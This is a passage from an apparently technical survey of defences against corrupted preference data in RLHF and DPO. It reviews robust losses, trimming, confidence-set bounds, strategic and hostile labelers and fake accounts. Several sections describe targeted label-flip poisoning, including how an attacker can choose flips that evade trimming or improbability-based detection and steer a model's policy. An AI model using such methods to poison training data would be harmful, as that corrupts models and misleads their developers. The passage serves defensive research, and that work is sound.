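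The missing factors can be large. The uniform bound includes a factor of e^(2L), where L limits the size of the features and therefore of the differences in reward. If L is 3, the factor is about 400. The √ε bound includes a factor of d^(3/2), which is 58 for a model with 15 features. At ε = 0.01, the bound for a one-step task is then about 5.8 before constants, while the largest possible gap between two policies under the same assumptions is about 7.7, so the guarantee rules out very little. For the bound to fall to a tenth of the largest possible gap, the corrupted share would have to be about 2 in 10,000.

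The proofs also require a lot of data. Under the weaker condition alone, the required number of comparisons grows as d⁵/ε³, or about 760 billion for 15 features and ε = 0.01. Most of these comparisons are needed to estimate slopes from noisy values. The learner that returns slopes directly needs d⁴/ε², or about 500 million if the coverage ratio is 1. These amounts are sufficient, and the method may well work with less data, but the proofs don't show that it does.

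### Why more data does not remove the error

If the attacker can alter a fixed share of the data, his false labels increase in step with the honest ones, so they don't average out as ordinary noise does. Mandal and colleagues note that most of their bounds have the form

suboptimality ≤ g(ε) + c/√N.

Collecting more data shrinks only the second term. Their bounds include only ε because they assume that N is large enough to ignore that term.

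No method could remove the first term entirely. Suppose ε is 3% and outputs A and B each win exactly half of the recorded comparisons. Honest labelers may have chosen A 53% of the time, with the attacker changing three labels in every hundred from A to B, or they may have chosen B 53% of the time, with the attacker changing three in every hundred from B to A. The second weight is 0.12 in the first case and −0.12 in the second, so output D is better than C by 0.12 in the first case and worse by the same amount in the second. The developer sees the same file in both cases. However many comparisons it contains, a method that always picks the same output loses 0.12 in one of the cases, and tossing a coin loses 0.06 on average in each.

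The unavoidable loss in this example is roughly proportional to ε, so the guarantee under uniform coverage is close to the best possible. Researchers don't yet know whether a loss proportional to √ε is unavoidable under weaker coverage. The known lower bounds are proportional to ε and apply to uniform coverage, so a better method may exist.

The confidence set has the same two parts, an allowance for corruption and an allowance for limited data. With 15 features, 100,000 comparisons, one step, a 5% chance of failure and ε = 0.01, the first is 0.23 and the second is about 0.004, so more data would make almost no difference. If a typical comparison involves a reward difference of 1, the set would even include a model that gives every output the same reward, because that model's average log-probability is only 0.11 below the true model's. A developer who used the formula as written would need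 ε to be below about 0.5% to rule out the possibility that labelers have no preferences. The factor of 6 in the formula comes from a worst-case proof, and a smaller one might work in practice.

The robust set stays wide enough to contain the truth as the dataset grows, unlike the confidence set in ordinary pessimism. If three labels in every hundred might be false, a developer who sees A win 49.5% of its comparisons can't conclude that the second weight is negative, and the robust method leaves the weight's sign undetermined.

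The error can vanish if the corrupted share shrinks. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) treat false labels as sparse outliers caused by factors such as personal bias, ambiguous context and lack of training. They prove that, if the number of false labels grows more slowly than the dataset and certain regularity conditions hold, their method, R³M, learns the true reward and identifies the outliers as the dataset grows.

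Suppose a file has 100 false labels among its first 10,000 comparisons, and the number of false labels grows as the square root of the file's size. At a million comparisons it would have 1,000 false labels, and their share would have fallen from 1% to 0.1%. The share could fall this way if an intruder had access for only a few days, or if the developer fixed a fault early. This is less plausible with careless workers, because a developer that hires ten times as many people will probably get about ten times as many careless ones. Bukharin and colleagues' condition would then fail, and a fixed ε would describe the situation better.

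### Several agents trained together

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to systems in which several agents act at once, such as autonomous vehicles sharing a road. Each entry in the dataset compares two courses of events and has one label per agent that records which course is better for that agent. An attacker can rewrite a share ε of the entries, including all the labels in each one.

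The agents in this model have different interests, which affect how they act on the road, but the theory doesn't treat them as strategic labelers. The labels are honest apart from the corrupted share.

With several agents, there may be no single best policy. Nika and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could gain by changing only its own. They measure the error by the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by such a change. If one car could gain 0.2 and another 0.1, the gap is 0.3.

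The rates match those for a single agent. Under uniform coverage, the gap is nearly proportional to ε. Under a weaker condition called unilateral coverage, it is proportional to √ε. This condition requires data on one equilibrium and on everything that could happen if a single agent departed from it. Data on the equilibrium alone isn't enough, because the developer can't tell whether an agent would gain by leaving it. In both cases, the bound is also proportional to the number of agents.

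Reaching √ε required a different technique. For one agent, the learner that returns slopes relies on a pairing of two optimisation problems, and Nika and colleagues say that no similar theory exists for games. They instead approximate the slope by robustly estimating the average difference in features between the two policies that generated the data. This approximation is biased, but they prove that the bias is small enough under unilateral coverage.

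Computation is a greater obstacle. The algorithms for finding a Nash equilibrium estimate the gap for every possible combination of policies, and the number of combinations grows rapidly as agents are added. Nika and colleagues therefore look for a coarse correlated equilibrium instead, in which agents can follow a shared random plan, much as drivers follow a traffic light that tells one to go and another to stop. The plan is an equilibrium if no agent would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. Nika and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly slower than polynomial, with the error from corruption still proportional to √ε.

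### What the developer has to supply

The developer has to choose ε, which determines both how many labels to trim and how wide to make the confidence set. If the true share of corrupted labels is larger than ε, the guarantee no longer applies. If it is much smaller, the developer throws away honest labels and becomes more cautious than necessary. For example, trimming clean data raised the weight on formality from 0.98 to 1.23.

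The labels themselves help little with this choice, because honest labelers make mistakes too. A developer might check a random sample of entries against a trusted source, such as the original log files. That could reveal tampering or a software fault, but not whether a labeler had read the answers.

The theory also assumes linear rewards, but developers often train the whole network, not just the final weights. Mandal and colleagues expect that robust methods for more general models could extend their result under uniform coverage. They know of no similar results for weaker coverage, where their search for the worst θ relies on the convexity that linear rewards guarantee. Nika and colleagues give another reason for keeping rewards linear: they know of no robust version of maximum likelihood for models much beyond logistic regression. Training with DPO requires separate bounds.

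All of these results depend on the assumption that honest labelers share one true reward. Under that assumption, the method cannot distinguish a labeler with unusual tastes from one who answers falsely, and whether developers should accept this is disputed.

Experiments so far show little about how the method performs on real feedback. Mandal and colleagues ran simulations with linear rewards in a large grid world, an artificial environment in which an agent moves between squares. They describe these simulations as preliminary and name fine-tuning a large language model on corrupted preferences as an interesting but challenging next test.

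## Robust losses and trimming for training directly on preferences

The defence by Mandal and colleagues protects a fitted reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't fit one, so a developer who uses it can't build a confidence set of rewards and choose from it pessimistically. To limit the effect of false labels, the developer has to change the loss (the quantity that training minimises) or leave out some of the data.

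### What a flipped label does to DPO

For each comparison, DPO measures how far training has shifted the model toward the output recorded as better:

gap = β × [ ln(π(winner) / π₀(winner)) − ln(π(loser) / π₀(loser)) ]

Here π is an output's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the earlier model, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. The gap stands in for a difference in reward. The Bradley-Terry formula turns it into p, the probability of the recorded label under the model, and the loss grows as p shrinks:

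p = 1 / (1 + e^−gap)

loss = −ln p

Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. Each label's gradient has a weight of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that label, so the least probable labels have the most influence on the gap.

Suppose the model favours a formal answer over a chatty one by a gap of 1. An honest label for the formal answer has a p of 73%, a loss of 0.31 and a pull of 0.27 toward formality. If someone flips the label, p is 27%, the loss is 1.31 and the pull is 0.73 toward chattiness. At a gap of 3, the two pulls would be 0.05 and 0.95. The pulls are in opposite directions and their sizes always add up to 1, so flipping a label changes the total pull by 1 at every stage of training.

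A small β magnifies the effect of flipped labels on the model's behaviour. Suppose 100 labelers compare the two answers, 73 of them choose the formal one, β is 0.1, and the earlier model was equally likely to give either answer. DPO makes the formal answer about 21,000 times as likely as the chatty one. If someone flips ten of the 73 labels, DPO makes it only about 205 times as likely.

### Correcting for random flips

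If labels flip at random with a known probability ε, the developer can subtract the expected effect of the flips. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use this loss:

corrected loss = [ (1 − ε) × loss of the recorded label − ε × loss of the opposite label ] / (1 − 2ε)

For the pair with a gap of 1 and a flip rate of 10%, the corrected loss is 0.19 if the label is right and 1.44 if it has flipped. Weighted by their probabilities of 90% and 10%, these average 0.31, the loss on clean data.

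The correction works only on average, because it adds ε / (1 − 2ε), here 0.125, to the pull of every label, right or flipped. A right label then has a pull of 0.39 and a flipped one 0.86. With nine right labels for every flipped one, the net pull per label is 0.27, the same as with clean data, while ordinary DPO gets only 0.17. But if the flips all fall on certain comparisons, the right labels there are too few to cancel them, and the correction strengthens the pull of the flipped labels.

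The robust loss increases random error by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. To match the accuracy of clean data, the developer needs about 1.6 times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the developer knows the flip rate, but in practice they tune it on held-out data.

They tested the method on a model that completes film reviews and used a sentiment classifier to score how positive the reviews were. After they flipped 40% of the labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and corrected DPO scored 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels. Conservative DPO, an older heuristic that adds a share of the opposite label's loss where corrected DPO subtracts it, scored 0.83.

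### Limiting how much one label can cost

Without knowing the flip rate, the developer can use a loss with a ceiling. The ordinary loss has none. It is 4.6 for a label with a p of 1% and 9.2 for one with a p of 0.01%, so a few false labels can dominate the total. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SquareχPO*, replace it with

squared loss = (1 − p)²,

which never exceeds 1. If 1% of labels are false, they can change the average squared loss by at most 0.01.

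Zhou and colleagues combine this loss with a second penalty for drifting from the earlier model, taken from a method called χPO. In DPO, an output that has become ten times as likely as under the earlier model gets an implicit reward of β × ln 10, or 2.3β. With the second penalty, it gets β × (10 + ln 10), or 12.3β. In DPO, an output would have to become about 220,000 times as likely to get that reward. The new penalty therefore keeps the model close to outputs that the data cover, much as pessimism does, and the guarantee requires the data to cover only the best policy.

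Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, prove a stronger guarantee for the same method. Both papers also treat privacy noise, but for corruption alone, the bound up to constants is

suboptimality ≤ κ × [ √(ln|Π| / n) + ε ],

where n is the number of comparisons and |Π| is the number of policies that training could produce. The factor κ depends on coverage and on the size of the rewards. The 2025 analysis had √ε in place of ε, so at a corrupted share of 1%, the last term falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The developer doesn't have to change anything in the training or supply a value for ε.

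A single pair shows why the error is of order ε. Suppose honest labelers choose output A 60% of the time, and a bad source that always answers B replaces 1% of the labels at random. The recorded share for A is then 59.4%. In general, corrupting a fraction ε of the labels shifts the best-fitting probability by at most ε, so its squared error is at most ε². The earlier analysis allowed a squared error proportional to ε, which gave an error bound of order √ε.

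No method can improve on ε by more than a constant factor, because different true rewards can produce the same recorded labels, however many are collected. Weng and colleagues derive this limit from a simpler problem, in which a learner picks among a few options and sees the actual reward of each one it tries. ε is already unavoidable in that problem, and learning from preferences is at least as hard.

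The improvement depends on Huber's contamination model, in which every label has the same small probability of being corrupted. An attacker who can read the dataset could instead flip every label on 1% of the prompts. If honest labelers agree 90% of the time on those prompts, a flexible model would learn 10% instead of 90%. The average squared error would be 0.0064, far above ε² = 0.0001. Its square root would be 0.08, so such an attacker could again cause an error on the scale of √ε.

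The corruption term also depends on the factor κ, which includes e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward, and the square root of a coverage coefficient. This coefficient is how many times more likely the best policy's outputs are under that policy than in the data, averaged over those outputs. If the coefficient is 4 and R is 1, κ is at least 15 and the corruption term at ε = 1% is about 0.15. If R is 3 instead, the term is about 8, which is more reward than any policy could lose.

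### Discounting improbable labels

Outlier methods also try to identify which labels are false. Bukharin and colleagues' R³M adds an adjustable offset to the reward difference in each comparison. The loss includes a penalty of λ per unit of offset, so training leaves most offsets at zero and uses them only for labels that fit badly. This caps each label's pull at λ. With λ = 0.8, for example, a label with a p of 5% gets an offset that raises p to 20%, which reduces its pull from 0.95 to 0.80. Comparisons with a nonzero offset are the suspected outliers.

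A cap still lets the most absurd label pull as hard as any other. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, want the pull to fade to nothing as a label becomes less probable, which statisticians call the redescending property. Their method, Hölder-DPO, uses the loss

−(1 + γ) p^γ + γ p^(1 + γ),

where γ sets how quickly improbable labels lose influence. They use γ = 2. The table shows the pull under each loss. A developer can rescale any loss, so only comparisons within a column matter.

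| p of the recorded label | Ordinary DPO | Corrected for 10% flips | R³M, λ = 0.8 | Squared loss | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 27% | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.02 | less than 0.001 |

Fujisawa and colleagues examined five earlier losses and wrote that no existing alignment method has the redescending property. The squared loss, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in the same year, has this property, as Hölder-DPO does. With γ = 1, the Hölder-DPO loss is −2p + p², which is the squared loss minus 1.

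Fading may keep a model from correcting an error it has already learned, because the model assigns low probability to the honest labels that contradict the error, and those labels then lose their influence.

After training, Fujisawa and colleagues use the model to find mislabelled pairs. They estimate the false share, rank all pairs by p and flag that share from the bottom. With γ = 2, their estimate simplifies to

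estimated false share = 1 − (average of p × average of p²) / (average of p³).

If three-quarters of the labels have a p of 90% and the rest have a p of zero, the formula gives 25%, as it should. It relies on the assumption that false labels have a p close to zero and honest ones don't.

When 40% of the labels on the film reviews were artificially flipped, 93% of the pairs that the method flagged were false. But it estimated the false share at only 24%, and the estimate depended heavily on γ, rising to 44% at γ = 8. Two larger language models were also tested with 40% of labels flipped. GPT-4 preferred the 8-billion-parameter model's answers to the reference answers 63% of the time with Hölder-DPO and 58% with ordinary DPO. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 65% and 60%.

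Fujisawa and colleagues then applied the method to HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without flipping any labels themselves. They estimated that about 25% of the labels were false. In many of the flagged pairs, both responses gave information that a model should have refused to give, and labelers ranked such pairs inconsistently. Removing the flagged pairs improved the results of every training method they tried, as judged by GPT-4. Ordinary DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the full data.

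The formula behind the 25% also counts ordinary Bradley-Terry noise, so the figure isn't the share of labels that someone got wrong or falsified. If every comparison had a reward difference of 1, every labeler were honest, and the model had learned the rewards exactly, the formula would still estimate that about 14% of the labels were false. The film-review test couldn't reveal this because its labels had no noise until the researchers added flips.

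### Removing the pairs whose flip would matter most

An attacker who flips labels on close comparisons can evade any method that looks for improbable labels. Yang and colleagues therefore remove the comparisons on which a flip could do the most damage, without trying to guess which labels are false.

Their analysis is for log-linear policies, in which training adjusts only a final layer of weights on fixed features. A label then pulls the weights along the difference in features between the two outputs. Since a flip always changes the pull by 1, it changes the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step, by a fixed amount. The size of that change is the comparison's score:

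score = β × the length of the difference in features.

Flipping a label swaps the winner and the loser but doesn't change the length, so an attacker who can only flip labels can't affect the scores. The developer calculates the scores once, before training.

Trim-K removes the K comparisons with the highest scores, where K is the maximum number of labels the attacker could have flipped. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but reduces their weights, most strongly for the highest scores. In the main experiment, K is 48,000 and the weights rise from 0.09 for the highest score to almost 1 at the cutoff.

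Trimming causes an error of its own, because the removed comparisons were also informative. Yang and colleagues compare the gradient after the attack and trimming with the one that ordinary DPO would have on the full, clean data. The difference has two parts:

gradient error ≤ bias from trimming + K × δ / (N − K),

where N is the number of comparisons and δ is the highest score that survives. The second part is the most that the remaining flips can do. Dividing the total by the curvature of the loss limits how far the final weights can move.

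Suppose ten of 1,000 comparisons have a score of 2, the rest have a score of 0.2, and the attacker can flip ten labels. Under ordinary DPO, the attacker can change the gradient by up to 10 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.02. Trimming the ten high-scoring comparisons reduces this maximum to 0.002. If those ten would have affected the gradient in about the same way as the rest, trimming adds almost no bias and is a large improvement.

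The bias could also be large. The general formula that Yang and colleagues give for it is

bias from trimming ≤ (K × δ + the sum of the K highest scores) / N,

or 0.022 in the example. The sum of the K highest scores divided by N is already the most that the attacker could do to ordinary DPO. So when the developer knows only the scores, the guarantee for Trim-K is never better than the one for no defence at all, and any advantage has to come from a bias below this limit.

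### Where trimming helps and where it hurts

The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset drawn from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped, which Yang and colleagues call a severe stress test. The table shows how far each trained policy is from the one DPO learns from clean labels, measured by KL divergence over 100 candidate answers, where zero means no difference. The versions with a penalty also keep the weights close to those of the earlier model.

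| Method | Random flips | Flips on the highest scores | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| DPO corrected for random flips | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

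Trim-K performs very well when the attacker flips exactly the comparisons that it removes. The remaining shortfall of 0.018 comes from losing 48,000 comparisons, and it would be the same if nobody had attacked the data and the developer still set K to 48,000.

The targeted attacker instead chose flips that together push the model toward a policy he wants, and only 42% of them were among the highest-scoring labels. Trimming therefore removed about 20,000 flipped labels along with 28,000 honest ones. The corrupted share fell only from 30% to 25%, and the model ended up further from the clean policy than with no defence.

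The correction for random flips worked best against random flips but worst against the targeted attack, where the flips no longer cancelled. *Dr. DPO*, the method from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), did almost as badly, at 1.066. It gives more weight to labels to which the model already assigns high probability, and these can be the flipped labels once the model has begun to fit them. Hölder-DPO and the squared loss also favour probable labels, so they may have the same weakness, but Yang and colleagues didn't test them. The best result against the targeted attack, 0.103, came from a method designed for changes in the population that supplies the preferences.

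Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. The resulting figures are KL divergences over two answers, so they aren't comparable with those above.

| Dataset | Share flipped | DPO | Trim-K | DPO with penalty | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
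| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

Trimming alone never clearly helped. At 30% corruption, nearly all of the improvement came from the penalty. At 5%, the penalty did more harm than the attack, and ordinary DPO did as well as any other method in the table.

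### Whether this is the first defence against chosen flips

Yang and colleagues describe their paper as "the first work to design DPO algorithms robust against such adversaries", meaning attackers who choose which labels to flip. The 2024 paper by Mandal and colleagues already had guarantees against chosen flips, but its method fits a separate reward model, so it doesn't contradict this claim about DPO. Yang and colleagues list it among defences against random noise or distribution shift, whereas Zhou and colleagues correctly describe it as a defence against adversarial corruption of both outputs and labels.

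SquareχPO comes closer because it trains directly on preferences and allows a bad source to give any answers, but the source can't choose which labels it replaces. R³M is the other near precedent. Bukharin and colleagues extend it to DPO, but their proof concerns learning the reward and needs a shrinking share of false labels. The claim by Yang and colleagues therefore seems right if it means a guarantee for DPO against any choice of a fixed number of label flips, but it would be wrong as a claim about RLHF in general.

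### Which guarantees cover neural networks

Most of these guarantees don't extend to training a whole network. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for log-linear policies, the error of their corrected loss vanishes with more data. Their bound for neural networks has an extra term, due to the network's curvature, that more data doesn't remove.

The results for SquareχPO hold for any class of policies that contains the best policy under the two drift penalties, and they weaken gradually if the class only comes close. Neural networks qualify, but the bound for them is large. If every possible setting of a model's seven billion 16-bit weights counts as a policy, ln|Π| is about 78 billion. With 100,000 comparisons, √(ln|Π| / n) is then about 880, before multiplying by κ. A less crude way of counting policies would give a smaller figure. The theorem also assumes that training finds the policy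 with the lowest loss in the whole class, which nobody can ensure for a large network.

The proof for Hölder-DPO also covers neural networks if their gradients are bounded and change smoothly. It describes how a very small share of false labels affects a model that has already learned from clean labels. It doesn't bound the suboptimality when a quarter of the labels are false.

Trim-K is harder to apply to a neural network because a flip no longer has a fixed effect. The effect depends on the current weights, so a comparison that is harmless at the start of training may matter a great deal later. Yang and colleagues tried the method on a network with only eight hidden units, again with a targeted attack on 30% of the labels. The distance from the clean policy was 0.213 for ordinary DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K, 0.141 for DPO with the penalty and 0.115 for Trim-K with the penalty. Recalculating the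 scores every 500 steps lowered the last figure to 0.106.

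## What each guarantee is worth when the other threat is the real one

A developer has to choose a defence before it knows who will corrupt the data, or why. It may train with a robust method and later learn that labelers were lying to steer the model, or use a strategyproof method and later find that an intruder has edited the data. In either case, part of the method's guarantee still holds.

### A robust method among labelers who want to steer it

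A robust method limits what a single dishonest labeler can do, because she supplies only some of the data. If ten labelers give 100 labels each, one of them can falsify at most 10% of the labels, so a guarantee for ε = 0.1 holds whatever her goal is.

That is a large share of corrupted data for the theory to handle. Under uniform coverage, Mandal and colleagues require honest comparisons to vary by at least 5ε in every direction of feature space. If each output's feature vector has length at most 1, a dataset can meet this requirement at ε = 0.1 only if it has eight or fewer features. Guarding against one liar among 1,000 labelers requires only ε = 0.001, which raises the limit to 800 features.

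Even where the guarantee applies, it gives labelers no reason to be honest. Suppose ten labelers compare pairs of outputs, and the two outputs in every pair differ by 1 in formality. Four labelers have a weight of 1 on formality, five have −1, and labeler 10 has 0.2. The developer pools the labels and drops the 10% that fit worst.

| | Formal output wins | Ordinary fit | Trimmed fit |
|---|---|---|---|
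| All ten are honest | 482 of 1,000 | −0.07 | −0.30 |
| Labeler 10 always picks the formal output | 527 of 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.35 |

If everyone is honest, the model becomes informal. Labeler 10 makes it formal by changing about 45 labels. If formality can range from −1 to 1, she gains 0.4, while average welfare falls from 0.08 to −0.08. Trimming increases her influence because it drops labels from whichever side is losing. Her lie moves the trimmed weight by 0.65 and the ordinary weight by only 0.18.

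The robust guarantee still holds. One reward with a weight of −0.07 describes the honest labels well, and a formal model scores only 0.14 lower than an informal one under that reward. The harm is small because opinion was almost evenly split. But labeler 10 still did better by lying, and the labelers who lost have the same reason to exaggerate in return.

### When all ten labelers exaggerate

Even if every labeler lies, the corrupted share of labels is usually much lower than 100%, because a lying labeler still gives many of the labels that she would have given honestly.

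Take ten labelers who all prefer output A to output B by 1, and who all answer as though the difference were 3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that each picks A rises from

1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.73 to 1 / (1 + e^−3) = 0.95.

Honest labelers would have picked A in 73 of every 100 comparisons, but the exaggerating labelers pick it in 95. To produce the same data from the honest labels, an attacker would have to change at least 22 of every 100 from B to A. For a robust method, ten exaggerating labelers are therefore equivalent to a corrupted share of 22%, and the same subtraction gives the equivalent share for other lies.

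| All ten answer as though A were better by | Share choosing A | Share of labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 73% | 0% |
| 3 | 95% | 22% |
| a very large amount | 100% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 23% |
| −1 | 27% | 46% |

Exaggeration can never change more than half of the labels, because it only replaces labels for the less-liked output, and honest labelers choose that output at most half the time. The last row is more worrying because all ten labelers report the opposite of what they want and the fitted reward has the wrong sign, yet only 46% of the labels are corrupted.

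A developer could set ε to 0.22 to cover the exaggeration, but with feature vectors no longer than 1, the coverage requirement would then allow at most three features. Trimming would also make the estimate worse. The true weight is 1, and ordinary fitting would give 3. Of every 100 labels, trimming would drop the 5 for B and 17 of those for A. The remaining 78 would all favour A, so the fitted weight would rise to the highest value the developer allows.

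In this example the error would not affect the choice of output, since A is better at any positive weight. But the ten labelers agree, so they had no reason to exaggerate. When labelers disagree, exaggeration can change the choice. The robust bound measures the loss against a single true reward, which labelers who disagree do not share.

Suppose nine labelers prefer A by 0.5, and a tenth prefers B by 6. If all ten are honest, A wins 56% of the pooled comparisons, so the method picks A. The corrupted share is zero, and the policy has no shortfall under the reward fitted to the pooled labels. But B would have increased welfare by an average of 0.15 per labeler. The tenth labeler's preference is twelve times as strong as each of the others', but the most she can do is choose B in every comparison she labels. A developer who wants to serve all ten labelers therefore can't treat the robust bound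 as a bound on lost welfare, however small ε is.

### A strategyproof method under attack

Strategyproofness holds up well when some labelers are hostile, meaning that they want to damage the model and do not respond to incentives. Its definition compares honesty with lying for every possible set of labels from the others, whether they are honest, self-interested or malicious. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove their bound on the incentive gap in the same way, so an honest labeler who learns that a tenth of the accounts belong to saboteurs still has almost nothing to gain by lying.

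The proof of the bound on social welfare assumes that every labeler is either honest or exaggerates in whatever way suits them best. A saboteur does neither, so the bound no longer holds. Eliaz (2002) makes the same point in *Fault Tolerant Implementation* about second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three people value a painting at 50, 40 and 30, and a fourth values it at 10 but bids 60. The first three can still do no better than bid honestly, but the painting goes to the person who values it least.

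The damage hostile labelers can do to a median depends on how many there are. Suppose honest weights on formality follow a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The developer accepts reports from −10 to 10, and every hostile labeler reports −10.

| Hostile share of reports | Median | Honest reports below the median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 44% | −0.55 |
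| 30% | −0.07 | 29% | −2.65 |
| 50% | lower than every honest report | none | −4.75 |

The median stays within the range of honest reports as long as fewer than half of the labelers are hostile. The mean is much less robust, because hostile labelers making up only 10% of the total can turn it negative.

But with enough data, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs uses only the sign of each median weight. In this example, a hostile share of 27% therefore has no effect on formality, while a share of 28% takes the model from fully formal to fully informal. Under a random dictator, hostile labelers' influence grows in proportion to their share of the pool, so if they are 10% of the pool, they decide 10% of the queries.

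A hostile 10% of labelers could do more harm across many features, because they can push on all of them at once. They can reverse any feature on which the majority among honest labelers is smaller than about 56%. With the same spread of opinion, the average weight on such a feature is below 0.14, so honest labelers lose at most 0.28 on average from each reversal. If opinion is that close on ten features, the total loss could reach 2.8.

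Strategyproofness itself fails under tampering, unlike under hostile labelers. It guarantees that a labeler does best by answering truthfully whatever the others' labels are, but only if her own labels reach the developer unchanged. Suppose she puts a weight of 0.1 on formality and so picks the more formal output in 52.5% of her comparisons. If an intruder switches three in every hundred of her labels from the formal output to the informal one, her recorded share falls to 49.5%, and the developer concludes that she prefers informal answers. If she expects this, she should exaggerate. Answering as though her weight were 1 would leave a recorded share of 70%.

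An intruder can also do much more damage than hostile labelers can with the same small share of the labels. Suppose every labeler has a weight of 0.1 and the intruder can change 1% of all labels. He needs to change about 2.5% of a labeler's file to reverse her estimate, so he can reverse 40% of the estimates, whereas hostile labelers who supply 1% of the labels control only 1% of the estimates. Trimming each file would not undo the changes, because a file with a share of 49.5% looks like the file of someone who mildly prefers informal answers.

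### Groups and fake accounts

A strategyproof rule isn't guaranteed to stop labelers from gaining by misreporting together. On a single feature, the median does resist groups. To make the model more formal, a group would need help from people who currently report wanting it informal, and they would lose by the change unless they were already lying. With several features, a group can gain by trading support, as two of the three labelers did in the earlier example. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) credits Sui and Boutilier with the general result that taking the median of each feature separately is strategyproof for individuals but not for groups.

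A robust method with ε set to 0.02 protects against a colluding group that supplies 2% of the data. A developer who fears a small organised group is therefore better off with the robust guarantee. The advantage disappears for large groups, because the bound becomes too loose to be useful well before the group reaches a majority.

A labeler can use fake accounts to manipulate a median even when every label is honest. In the earlier example with formality weights of −0.2, −0.3 and 0.4, the median made the model informal. If the third labeler opens a second account and reports 0.4 from both, the two middle reports become −0.2 and 0.4, and their midpoint of 0.1 makes the model formal. Both reports match her real preference, but she misstates how many people share it. Strategyproofness doesn't rule this out because its definition takes the list of labelers as given.

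In a larger pool, this takes more work. Suppose 2,387 labelers, as many as in Community Alignment, split 60% to 40% on a feature. Someone in the minority would need 478 extra accounts to reverse the result. At 57 comparisons per account, that is about 27,000 labels, which would be tedious for a person but easy for a script.

Payments have the same weakness. Two departments can avoid VCG charges by making the same huge claim, and one department could do this alone by using two names. Under peer prediction, someone with several accounts may be paired with herself.

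The 478 accounts supply about 17% of the labels, so a robust method would need an ε of at least 0.17. If opening an account costs nothing, no fixed ε is safe. The developer then needs evidence outside the labels, such as identity checks or its own judgement of some outputs. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) studies a crowd in which an unknown set of workers is reliable and the rest may be adversarial. It proves that a manager who rates a small number of items by hand can still select almost all the good items and few bad ones.

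### Two reasons for uniform coverage

Both accounts use uniform coverage, but for different reasons, and a dataset can meet one account's requirement and fail the other's.

To limit the gain from lying, Kleine Buening and colleagues need the labeler's data to cover more than the best policy. A lie may lead to a policy far from the best one, and if her data don't cover that policy, she could gain a lot from the error in her estimated parameter.

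Mandal and colleagues worry about an attacker who concentrates changes where there is little data. The fitted parameter can then be far from the true one, even though only a small share of the data is false.

The difference shows when the developer collects more data. Suppose that in 1% of comparisons the two outputs differ by 1 in humour, and in the rest they don't differ.

- Against lying, the developer can make up for thin coverage with volume. The coverage coefficient κ is at least 10 if policies can differ by 1 in humour. With 15 features, the main part of the incentive gap, κ√(d/n), is then 1.2 at 1,000 comparisons per labeler and 0.12 at 100,000.
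- Against corruption, more data of the same kind does not help. If ε is 1%, the attacker can rewrite every comparison that involves humour, however many there are. To meet the requirement of five times ε, at least 5% of the comparisons would have to differ in humour.

A developer who wants both kinds of protection also has to give every labeler comparisons that vary in all the features. Suppose there are ten features and ten labelers, and each labeler judges comparisons that differ only in one feature, a different one for each labeler. Their combined data cover all ten features equally well, which is what a robust method needs. But each labeler's own data contain nothing about the other nine features, so the bound on her incentive gap is infinite.

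An attacker who can rewrite outputs can even make coverage look better than it is. In the earlier example, he changed one of 100 recorded differences in formality from 1 to 100, which raised the average squared difference from 1 to about 101. By that measure the data look far more informative, and the confidence set for the weight on formality becomes about ten times narrower. The strategic account has no defence against this because it assumes labelers can only choose labels.

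### Rules for crowds that are both self-interested and hostile

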